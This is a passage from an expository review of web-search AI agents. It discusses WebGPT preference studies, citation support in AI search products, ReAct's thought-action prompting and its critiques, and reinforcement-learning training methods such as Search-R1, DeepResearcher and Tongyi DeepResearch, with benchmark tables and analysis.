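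Experts do seem to look for different things than contractors do. Xu, Song and colleagues read 50 explanations that their experts gave for their choices and 50 from WebGPT's contractors. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 cases and the contractors in 20. Completeness, which selective quotation damages, was decisive for the experts 12 times and for the contractors 6 times. The contractors more often cited conciseness and specific detail. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

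Whether people reward bad citations seems to depend on who is voting. In the Search Arena votes, Miroyan and colleagues found that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, and that citations contradicting the claim had no significant effect. But *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, a mismatch that is easy to spot. None of these findings shows that voters would notice when an answer left out evidence.

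### Loaded questions

A question can also push an agent towards one side of the evidence. To test this, the WebGPT team took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, they asked whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. All three sizes of WebGPT answered the 60 questions. The team marked an answer as inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

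Affirming questions tended to produce more inaccurate answers, though Nakano and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because each model answered just 20 questions of each kind. Answers from all three models rejected the false belief more often than they endorsed it, especially those from the larger models, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this. Elsewhere, the team writes that WebGPT "usually accepts the implicit assumptions made by questions", which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

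An agent can add its own assumptions when it answers a neutral question. The team asked the cloned model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", to newer search products. They counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either points in favour or points against. This was true of 55% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches at length and writes a long report, and 95% of those from Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper. In one example, GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to both opposing versions of the same question. But the main results don't include answers to neutral versions of the questions for comparison, so it isn't clear how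 much of the one-sidedness the wording caused.

### Whether citations support the claims

The same audit, from August 2025, measured how often a cited page supported the statement attached to it. GPT-5 scored 79% in deep research mode and 31% in ordinary web search, so the scaffold around a model can greatly affect how well its citations support its statements. The other deep research products scored between 50% and 72%. A language model made these judgements, which had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones.

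Two studies from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and reached very different figures. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected summaries for trending searches and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the other 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

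*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions. An automatic checker found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements it could assess. The checker was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and different checker explain some of the gap between the studies. Difficulty probably doesn't explain much, because support in their data fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The unit of measurement may matter too, because a sentence that makes three claims can fail if one is unsupported, whereas checking each claim separately gives credit for the other two.

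The health study also compared how well citations supported the answers with the quality of those answers, which a language model graded against criteria written by physicians. The two were essentially unrelated (a correlation of 0.01). Summaries without citations earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39%.

Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Google's Gemini may answer mostly from memory, or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that match. WebGPT has to save its quotes before it starts writing, so it can't write the answer first, but it could still answer mostly from memory. The study did not compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval, which would be necessary to tell the explanations apart.

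## How ReAct alternates thoughts with searches, and what it gained

In ReAct, unlike WebGPT, the model writes a thought before each search. It learns this format from a few worked examples in its prompt instead of thousands of human demonstrations. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct mainly with PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, without training it further.

### Thoughts as actions

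Let A be the set of actions that the environment accepts, such as a search for a particular article. ReAct enlarges this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible text. When the agent picks an action from A, the environment returns an observation. When it picks a piece of text from L, that text is a thought, and the environment does nothing. A thought â_t changes only the context:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

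A thought therefore brings in no outside facts, but it can still help because a language model works out its next output from the text in its context. In the lighthouse example, an agent without thoughts has to get from a page about the lighthouse to a query about Ada Renwick in a single step. An agent that first writes "the architect was Ada Renwick, so I need her birthplace" has already worked out whom to search for and what to find when it writes the query.

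The model can also use thoughts to split a question into parts, pull the relevant fact out of a page, supply common knowledge, do simple arithmetic or suggest a new query after a failed search. A thought can be false, and the next action doesn't have to follow from it.

A thought can be any text, so learning from scratch which thoughts are useful would be very hard. ReAct therefore relies on a model that already writes sensible text. For question answering, Yao and colleagues made the model alternate strictly between thoughts and actions. For tasks that can take dozens of actions, they let the model decide when to write a thought.

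### Three commands for Wikipedia

The search experiments used two datasets. HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions written from Wikipedia passages. FEVER contains claims that the model has to label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information to decide. The model received only the question or claim and could use three commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| search[entity] | Returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with that name or, if there isn't one, the names of similar articles |
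| lookup[string] | Returns the next sentence in the article that contains the string |
| finish[answer] | Ends the episode with that answer |

Yao and colleagues made this tool weak on purpose, to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to work out in words what to look for. It needs an article's exact title and shows only a small part of the text, whereas retrieval systems of the time could match a whole question against millions of passages. Thoughts are probably more valuable with this tool than they would be with a search engine that handles vague queries well.

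For the prompt, the team picked six HotpotQA questions at random from the training set and wrote a full trajectory for each by hand. For FEVER they wrote three. Adding more examples did not improve the results.

Yao and colleagues made the baseline prompts by deleting parts of the same trajectories. Deleting the thoughts gives "Act", an agent that searches without writing out its reasoning. Deleting the actions and observations gives chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons from memory. Deleting all three leaves only questions and answers, which they call standard prompting.

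### The Colorado orogeny example

One of the six HotpotQA examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. The thoughts and observations below are paraphrased.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area that its eastern sector reaches, then find that area's elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
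| 2 | The eastern sector isn't mentioned here, so look it up | lookup[eastern sector] | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The area is the High Plains, so search for its elevation | search[High Plains] | The name refers to one of two distinct regions |
| 4 | Search for the region in the United States instead | search[High Plains (United States)] | From east to west, the land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
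| 5 | That range is the answer | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

In the first thought, the agent turns the question into a three-part plan. In the second, it notes that something is missing from the page, so it looks within the same article instead of starting a new search. The third carries forward the one name that links the two halves of the question. In the fourth, the agent decides how to proceed after an ambiguous result but doesn't give the reason, which is presumably that Colorado is in the United States. In the fifth, it picks the answer out of a longer passage.

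The Act version of this example keeps all five actions and all four observations but omits the thoughts, which gave the plan and linked each observation to the next action. A model that imitates this version has to go straight from "one of two distinct regions" to the right article title. Yao and colleagues think thoughts matter most at the end, when the agent has to combine several observations into an answer. In one HotpotQA question they illustrate, the Act agent ran its searches but could not produce the correct answer from what it had found.

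A person wrote this trajectory as an example for the model to imitate, so it doesn't show what the model achieved. Because the person chose the actions with the thoughts in mind, the Act prompt contains well-reasoned actions without the reasoning behind them.

The chain-of-thought version states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains, gives the elevation range, then gives the answer. A model that imitates this version has to recall both facts. Without them, it can still write two confident-sounding sentences in the same form.

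### Scores on HotpotQA and FEVER

| Method, with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Act | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct first, then memory | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Memory first, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best supervised systems | 67.5% | 89.5% |

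Adding thoughts to searches gained 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. Both gains are small, though they point the same way.

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points below chain-of-thought prompting and slightly below standard prompting, neither of which used tools. These gaps may be chance. When Yao and colleagues compared PaLM with GPT-3 on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, ReAct scored 29.4% with PaLM and 30.8% with GPT-3, so its score with PaLM can apparently shift by two points depending on the questions. It is safer to conclude that access to Wikipedia through this tool gave PaLM no measurable advantage on HotpotQA. As with WebGPT on TriviaQA, the score alone doesn't show how much the agent had to look up.

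On FEVER, by contrast, ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than chain-of-thought. Yao and colleagues point out that a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail, so consulting an accurate source helps more than relying on a rough memory.

Every prompting method fell far short of the best supervised systems, which other researchers had trained specifically on these kinds of question. But prompted agents needed only a handful of examples.

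### Rules for switching between search and memory

The best results came from combining ReAct with self-consistency, a method in which the model writes many chains of thought for one question and the software takes the most common answer. Yao and colleagues used 21 chains per question. Self-consistency alone, without searching, scored 33.4% on HotpotQA, six points more than ReAct alone.

Under one rule for combining the two methods, the software searches first. If ReAct has not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on FEVER, the software uses the majority answer from memory instead. This limit loses few correct answers, because successful searches usually end sooner. Only 0.84% of the HotpotQA trajectories that reached a correct answer took seven steps.

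The fallback only affects questions that ReAct left unanswered, which would otherwise score zero. It raised the HotpotQA score from 27.4% to 35.1%. If both figures cover the same questions, the model answered 7.7% of them correctly from memory after the search had failed. Those answers account for more than a fifth of the best HotpotQA score.

The opposite rule first has the model answer n times from memory. If the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times, the software treats that answer as unreliable and runs ReAct. With 21 samples, it searches when the most common answer appears ten times or fewer. This rule worked best on FEVER, where it scored 4.2 points more than memory alone. It cannot help when the model is consistently wrong. If 15 of the 21 samples give the same false answer, the software accepts it without a search.

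Both rules made sampling more efficient. With only three to five samples, the combined methods did as well as self-consistency did with 21.

### Why the trajectories failed

Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories to find out how ReAct and chain-of-thought differ. For each method, they took 50 trajectories with right answers and 50 with wrong answers, as judged by exact match. The first two columns of figures below show their results for the wrong answers. The last two show these results multiplied by each method's overall failure rate, 72.6% for ReAct and 70.6% for chain-of-thought, to estimate how common each problem was across all questions.

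| Cause of failure | ReAct, share of failures | Chain-of-thought, share of failures | ReAct, share of all questions | Chain-of-thought, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% | 34% | 11% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | n/a | 17% | n/a |
| Hallucination | 0% | 56% | 0% | 40% |
| Correct but worded differently | 29% | 28% | 21% | 20% |

The samples are small, so the estimates are rough, but they explain why the two scores are so close. Searching removed hallucinations that had caused wrong answers on about 40% of questions. But the share of questions lost to reasoning errors rose by about 23 percentage points, and useless searches caused wrong answers on another 17%, which almost exactly offset the gain.

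Many of ReAct's reasoning errors were loops, in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues suspect that their decoding method, which always chose the most likely next piece of text, was partly responsible. They also think the fixed alternation of thoughts, actions and observations gives the model less flexibility in structuring its reasoning. Consistent with this, chain-of-thought made far fewer reasoning errors.

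A useless search did more harm than wasting one step, because the model then struggled to recover and find a better query. The problem came partly from the search tool, which accepted only exact titles and so would return nothing useful more often than a good search engine would. The 23% figure is therefore weak evidence of how later agents fail on the live web.

The 0% for hallucination covers only ReAct's wrong answers. Among its correct answers, 6% came with made-up facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought. These figures represent three and seven cases out of 50 each, too few to show a reliable difference. The three ReAct cases do show that a searching agent can reach the right answer through false statements.

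### Training on 3,000 trajectories

When ReAct was tested by prompting the smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, it was the worst of the four basic methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and searching from a few examples.

The researchers then fine-tuned these smaller models on 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the correct answer, training each model to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations when given the question. They did the same with 3,000 correct outputs from each of the other methods.

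After this training, ReAct performed best of the four methods. Its fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and its fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Standard and chain-of-thought models did much worse, and began to deteriorate after relatively little training. Yao and colleagues think this is because these models learned to memorise facts, some of them false, while the other two learned to look facts up. A way of searching helps with new questions more often than a memorised fact does.

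On HotpotQA, searching did slightly worse than relying on memory when the model learned from a prompt, but clearly better when it learned from thousands of examples. Those examples were selected for their correct final answers, which don't guarantee sound reasoning. If the 6% rate from the hand analysis applies here, about 180 of the 3,000 training trajectories contained something made up.

### Shopping and household tasks

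ReAct gained much more on two tasks that require long series of actions. One, WebShop, is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and has to search, compare products, choose options and buy. It succeeds if its purchase meets every requirement.

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with goals such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps.

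| Method | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 30.1% | 45% with the best of six prompts |
| ReAct | 40.0% | 71% with the best of six prompts, 57% on average |
| Imitation learning | 29.1% | 37% for the best of eight runs |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 28.7% | n/a |
| Expert people | 59.6% | n/a |

The WebShop comparison used 500 requests, so the ten-point gain from thoughts is unlikely to be chance. ReAct had one worked example, while the imitation-learning agent had trained on 1,012 human trajectories. From reading the results, Yao and colleagues found that thoughts helped the model connect a request to a messy product listing. In one thought, for instance, the model noted that a bench sold in a 39-by-18-by-18-inch size and in blue seemed to suit a request for a space-saving ottoman. Human experts still did far better. They looked at many more products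 and rewrote their queries more often.

In ALFWorld, agents without thoughts failed to break the goal into smaller ones or lost track of what they had already done. Yao and colleagues also tried a version whose thoughts could only restate the goal and the current subgoal. Its best success rate was 53%, compared with 71% for full ReAct, which suggests that the content of the thoughts affected PaLM's performance.

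The ReAct paper gives one example of a person changing the agent's behaviour by editing its thoughts. The agent was failing a game after writing a false sentence. The person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, and the agent then succeeded. Its actions clearly depended on the edited text, but the hints came from the person, so the example doesn't show how much the model's own thoughts help.

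### Do the thoughts cause the gain?

ReAct and Act used the same examples, except that Act's had the thoughts removed, so the comparison is fair for PaLM. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) examined how ReAct performs with other models and which features of the prompt matter. They kept the ALFWorld games and ReAct's code, and changed only the two worked examples that precede each game. A journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added the Act baseline and tests on WebShop.

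One change moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, so that the model planned once and then acted. Another replaced the thoughts with the placebo sentence "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." A third used examples of a different household task, so that a model that had to heat something, for instance, saw two examples of putting an object somewhere. The table gives ALFWorld success rates from the journal version.

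| Model | Act | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance depends mainly on how similar the examples are to the task, and that alternating thoughts with actions contributes little. The last column is their strongest evidence, because every model's performance collapsed when neither example matched the task, even though the tasks share most of their actions. When the prompt contained six examples, one for each type of task, the models that could fit it into their context did about as well as they had with ReAct's original prompt. The models apparently needed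 at least one example of the type of task they were given.

The similarity of the examples to the task helps explain why ReAct works, but it can't alone explain why ReAct beat Act. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, both agents had equally similar examples, yet ReAct scored 71% and Act 45%. Similarity could help explain this gap if the benefit of thoughts depended on having matching examples. Testing that would require results for Act with examples of another task, which Bhambri and colleagues do not report.

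Comparing Act with ReAct on newer models gives more direct evidence about thoughts, but the results are mixed. GPT-4 scored 43 points lower with thoughts, a difference far too large to be chance. Claude scored 13 points higher, but it played only 60 games, so this amounts to eight games. The gain for GPT-3.5-Instruct depends on the version of the study. The 2024 version gives its ReAct score as 44.7%, which would put it level with Act.

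The placebo results are mixed too. Empty thoughts did not hurt the performance of GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, so these models probably made little use of the original thoughts. But with empty thoughts, Claude's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the content of thoughts barely matters.

Formatting may explain some of the low scores. The game accepts only exact commands. GPT-4o scored zero under every condition, with or without thoughts, because it kept adding explanations to its actions. Claude also scored zero until the researchers told it to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%.

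A further test replaced 36 names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge". GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. But some words in the journal version's sample prompt were apparently garbled by an automatic find-and-replace. The command "open" became "oballpointpen", and "potato" became "saucepanato". If the models saw this prompt, they were copying a command that the game doesn't recognise, and the test is weak evidence about the effect of synonyms.

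The WebShop results are also hard to interpret. No model scored above 9% under any condition, whereas PaLM originally scored 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. Bhambri and colleagues did not have the original requests, so they drew new ones at random, which they suggest were less similar to the worked example.

Another study casts doubt on that explanation. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), Zhou, Tie and colleagues also ran ReAct with a version of GPT-4o on WebShop, and it succeeded on 81.8% of 55 tasks. When Bhambri and colleagues ran GPT-4o with ReAct, it succeeded on 2.24% of requests in one experiment and 4% in another. On ALFWorld, it scored 89.1% in Zhou and colleagues' tests and zero in Bhambri and colleagues'. Gaps this large probably come from differences in the scaffolds, such as how the software reads the model's output.

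Both versions of the critique deal with planning tasks, and Verma and colleagues deliberately left out the search tasks HotpotQA and FEVER. In ALFWorld, an agent can write a complete plan before its first move: find the object, take it, and put it in the right place. A searching agent can plan in outline, as the first thought in the Colorado example does, but it can't write "search for the High Plains" until it has read that name on a page. Moving all the thoughts to the start might therefore do more harm in a search than it did in ALFWorld.

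### Question answering with newer models

Zhou and colleagues come closer to filling this gap because they also tested on HotpotQA. They ran four models with and without ReAct's thoughts and, in a separate experiment, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy with ReAct | Without thoughts | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3% | 30.9% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 32.7% | 36.4% |
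| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.9% | 43.6% | 29.1% |

With 55 questions, each one is worth 1.8 points. Removing thoughts changed the first three results by one or two questions each, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got seven more questions right without them. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before they reply, so removing ReAct's thoughts doesn't stop them from reasoning. The added thoughts may be redundant or get in the way. PaLM had no such training, and without thoughts it went directly from an observation to an action.

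The last column bears on the claim about similar examples. On ALFWorld, removing the examples sharply lowered some models' scores, with GPT-4o falling from 89.1% to 5.5% and Llama from 83.6% to 10.9%. On HotpotQA, no model lost more than one question. Having no examples isn't the same as having misleading ones, but these results suggest that the heavy dependence on examples that Verma and colleagues found is more specific to ALFWorld, with its unfamiliar commands and set routines, than to question answering.

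Zhou and colleagues also noticed that reasoning can interfere with searching. Reasoning models sometimes wrote out several future steps at once and made up the observations, instead of waiting for the environment to return real ones. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes related failures in a model that directs other tools. In one, the model reasoned that an online document was out of reach and gave up without searching. In another, a strong prior belief led it to search for confirmation, while the same model without explicit thinking sent a neutral query and found the answer. In the lighthouse example, a model might search for "Ada Renwick born in Port Ellary" because it vaguely associates her with that town. The results would favour pages that mention Port Ellary, whether or not she was born there.

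Evidence from the live web is more favourable to thoughts, at least for a model built to use them. MiniMax (2025), the Chinese company behind the M2 model, had M2 reason between its actions and compared keeping its earlier thoughts in the context, as ReAct does, with discarding them. On BrowseComp, M2 scored 44.0% with its earlier thoughts and 31.4% without them.

The 12.6-point drop is larger than any gain or loss that thoughts produced for PaLM on HotpotQA, perhaps because BrowseComp questions take many more steps and leave more to keep track of. M2's developer published the figures to persuade customers to keep the thoughts in. M2 was also designed to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so part of the drop may come from using it in a way it wasn't designed for. The comparison shows that M2 relies on its earlier thoughts when it searches, but not whether a model trained from the start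 to search without them would do worse.

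## How later agents are trained to search

The small models that Yao and colleagues fine-tuned learned to search by copying 3,000 successful trajectories. In early 2025, researchers began letting models write their own trajectories during training and rewarding the ones that ended in a correct answer. *ReSearch* (2025) describes one system that learned this way without examples of reasoning to imitate. In *Search-R1* (2025), Jin, Zeng and colleagues describe another system, built at about the same time, and test which parts of the method matter.

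### How Search-R1 writes a trajectory

Jin and colleagues used the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced ReAct's worked examples with a short instruction for the model to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. Markers in the text separate the reasoning, queries, search results and answer.

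The trajectory is a single piece of text that grows as the model works. The model writes until it completes a query or an answer. If it writes a query, the software inserts the three passages that match it best into the text, and the model continues from there. The episode ends when the model gives an answer. If the model produces neither, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and needs rethinking. The model gets up to four actions per question.

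One test question asked for the city and state where the singer behind the fragrance "Curious" was born. The trained model made three searches.

| Query | What the search returned |
|---|---|
| Curious fragrance information | "Curious" is a fragrance by Britney Spears |
| Britney Spears birthplace | Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi |
| McComb, Mississippi location | McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi |

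The model then gave the correct answer. A version trained without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". In the thought before its third search, the model named the city and state, then wrote that it still needed to find them. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as the model verifying its conclusion, but it looks more like a redundant search than a check. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training did little to discourage such searches.

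### The objective and the mask

The reward r is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues chose not to train a reward model like WebGPT's, because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward and a reward model adds cost. They also gave no reward for searching or for using the right format. Training looks for the policy that maximises

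E[r(x, y)] − β KL[π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R)]

where x is the question, y is the trajectory, R is the search engine, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model. As in WebGPT, the second term penalises the model for moving too far from the reference. Here β is 0.001.

The trajectory y includes retrieved passages that the model did not write. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the probability of every token in a successful trajectory, so after a correct answer about Britney Spears, it would make the model more likely to write the retrieved Wikipedia passages itself, which is unrelated to searching well.

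Jin and colleagues solve this by masking the retrieved text. They set I(y_t) = 1 for tokens that the model wrote and I(y_t) = 0 for tokens that came from the search engine. Their main algorithm, PPO, then maximises the average of the following quantity over the tokens with I(y_t) = 1:

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) A_t)

The ratio ρ_t is the updated model's probability of writing the token, divided by the model's probability of writing it when it produced the trajectory. The clip function limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, so making a successful token more than 1.2 times as likely in one round of updates does not improve the PPO objective any further. The advantage A_t is how much better the result was than expected. With the settings that Jin and colleagues used, and ignoring the small KL penalty, it equals the final reward minus a second model's prediction of that reward. If the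 prediction just before a query was 0.3 and the final answer was right, earning a reward of 1, the advantage is 0.7, and training makes the query more likely.

The model can still read the masked passages and use them to choose its next action. Masking raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model from 34.3% to 43.1% and that of the 3-billion-parameter model from 26.2% to 30.3%.

The number of passages returned per search also affected the results. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that a single passage often lacks the needed fact, while five add so much irrelevant text that the model may learn to rely less on its search results.

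### What the training gained

Search-R1 was trained on the combined training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match scores on those two question sets and five others. "Retrieve once" is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. The version without search was trained on the same questions with the same kind of reward.

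| Question set | Retrieve once | Trained without search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (used in training) | 34.9% | 29.7% | 48.0% |
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 29.9% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| TriviaQA | 58.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | 39.2% | 20.2% | 45.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5% | 27.3% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue | 5.8% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | 20.8% | 29.6% | 43.2% |
| Average | 30.4% | 27.6% | 43.1% |

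Jin and colleagues describe this as a 41% improvement over retrieving once, a relative figure that corresponds to an absolute gain of 12.7 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from how the answers were worded. Search-R1 earned a reward only when its answer matched the reference exactly, so its training strongly favored the expected style. The retrieve-once model had no such training.

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran Search-R1 and their own retrieve-once system on samples of these question sets and had a language model mark the answers. Search-R1's advantage disappeared on questions that usually need only one fact: it scored 60.0% against 59.6% on Natural Questions, 76.2% against 75.8% on TriviaQA, and 47.0% against 48.8% on PopQA. Its advantage remained large on multi-hop questions, at 63.0% against 43.8% on HotpotQA and 27.5% against 10.0% on MuSiQue. The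 training apparently taught the model to handle questions that take several searches, but did little for questions that take one.

The benefit of training with search also varied with the size of the model. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions, one 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 scored 8.8%, compared with 22.4% for its counterpart trained without search. With 14 billion parameters, Search-R1 scored 52.8% and its counterpart 48.8%, a difference of five questions. The larger model could probably answer many of the questions from memory.

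### Training on the live web

Zheng and colleagues object that an agent like Search-R1 trains in an unrealistically clean environment. Its corpus always contains the information the agent needs, in short passages of plain text. On the live web, the information may be missing, out of date or spread over several sites. Search results also vary in quality, and some sites block automated visitors or send them irrelevant content. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained their agent, DeepResearcher, with a live search engine throughout.

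This training took a lot of engineering. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempted 256 questions 16 times each, producing 4,096 trajectories of up to ten tool calls. A cluster of 50 servers handled the searches and page visits and retried any that failed. If the model repeated a query within a set period, such as a week, the software returned the stored results, so the training was not entirely live. A separate reading agent went through long pages one segment at a time, noted anything relevant, and could abandon a page if its opening segments were useless.

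The reward was −1 for a badly formatted output and otherwise the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has P = 1 and R = 1/2, so it earns 2/3, whereas it would earn nothing under exact match. But the wrong answer "Jackson, Mississippi" earns 1/2.

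DeepResearcher's 80,000 training questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. To encourage real searching, Zheng and colleagues removed every question that the original model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts without search. Although DeepResearcher learned to search the live web, it trained on short, well-defined questions whose answers, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, ultimately come from Wikipedia.

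They compared it with Search-R1 and with R1-Searcher, another agent trained by reinforcement learning on a local corpus. A language model judged the answers.

| Question set | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.0% | 52.3% | 61.9% |
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 53.1% | 64.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| MuSiQue | 27.5% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
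| Bamboogle | 57.6% | 65.6% | 72.8% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise Bamboogle because some of its questions require information outside Wikipedia. DeepResearcher beat R1-Searcher by 7.2 points on Bamboogle, and the researchers conclude that training on the real web is a "fundamental requirement" for robust research skills.

The comparison is too weak to show that training on the live web produces a better search agent than training on a local corpus. DeepResearcher's 7.2-point lead on Bamboogle amounts to nine questions, which could be chance. During the test, Search-R1 searched its local copy of Wikipedia, and R1-Searcher, according to Zheng and colleagues, restricted every query to English Wikipedia. DeepResearcher could read any site, so it may have won because it had access to more pages rather than because of how it was trained. It also trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which Search-R1 did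 not, and this probably accounts for much of the 19-point gap between them on that set. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one using a local corpus and the other the live web, and then let both search the live web.

Zheng and colleagues also give examples of DeepResearcher making plans, checking an answer it had already found, changing its query after a poor result, and declining to answer when it found nothing. They don't report how often it did any of these. The reward gave no credit for declining, so training did not directly encourage it.

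*LiteResearcher* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of live training. It argues that the real web's noise and instability are the main obstacle to scaling up reinforcement learning, and it trains its agent in an isolated virtual copy of the web. Both positions can be partly right. An agent may need practice with messy pages, but if a site fails to load, a good query can lead to a wrong answer, and training then discourages that query.

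### Tongyi DeepResearch

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab combined the two approaches. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. The team kept ReAct's loop of thoughts, actions and observations because they expected more elaborate, hand-designed systems to become obsolete as models improved. The agent can search the web, visit pages, run Python code, search Google Scholar and read files.

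The team generated its training questions automatically, since writing hard research questions by hand is slow and expensive. Software collects facts from the web into a network of linked people, places and things, then turns a small part of that network into a question. It makes the question harder by replacing specific details with vague ones. One published example describes an army officer who governed a western North American territory, his mounted unit, and a coin that commemorated a mineral discovery, without naming any of them. It asks which regiment the unit later changed places with (the 12th Cavalry Regiment). An agent has to work out which unit the clues describe before it can search for that unit by name.

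Automatic generation can also produce bad questions. Another published example, from chemistry, asks by what percentage a silicon–nitrogen bond lengthens and which orbital interaction weakens the most. The reference answer omits the percentage, and it names an orbital of a silicon–carbon bond, although neither molecule in the question has such a bond. An agent that reasoned correctly would get no reward. One example can't show how common such errors are, and the team says its method allows efficient checking of answers.

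Training had three main stages:

1. In "mid-training", the model learned to predict the next token in large amounts of synthetic agent behaviour, such as plans, reasoning steps and choices between possible actions. The context was 32,000 tokens at first and later 128,000.
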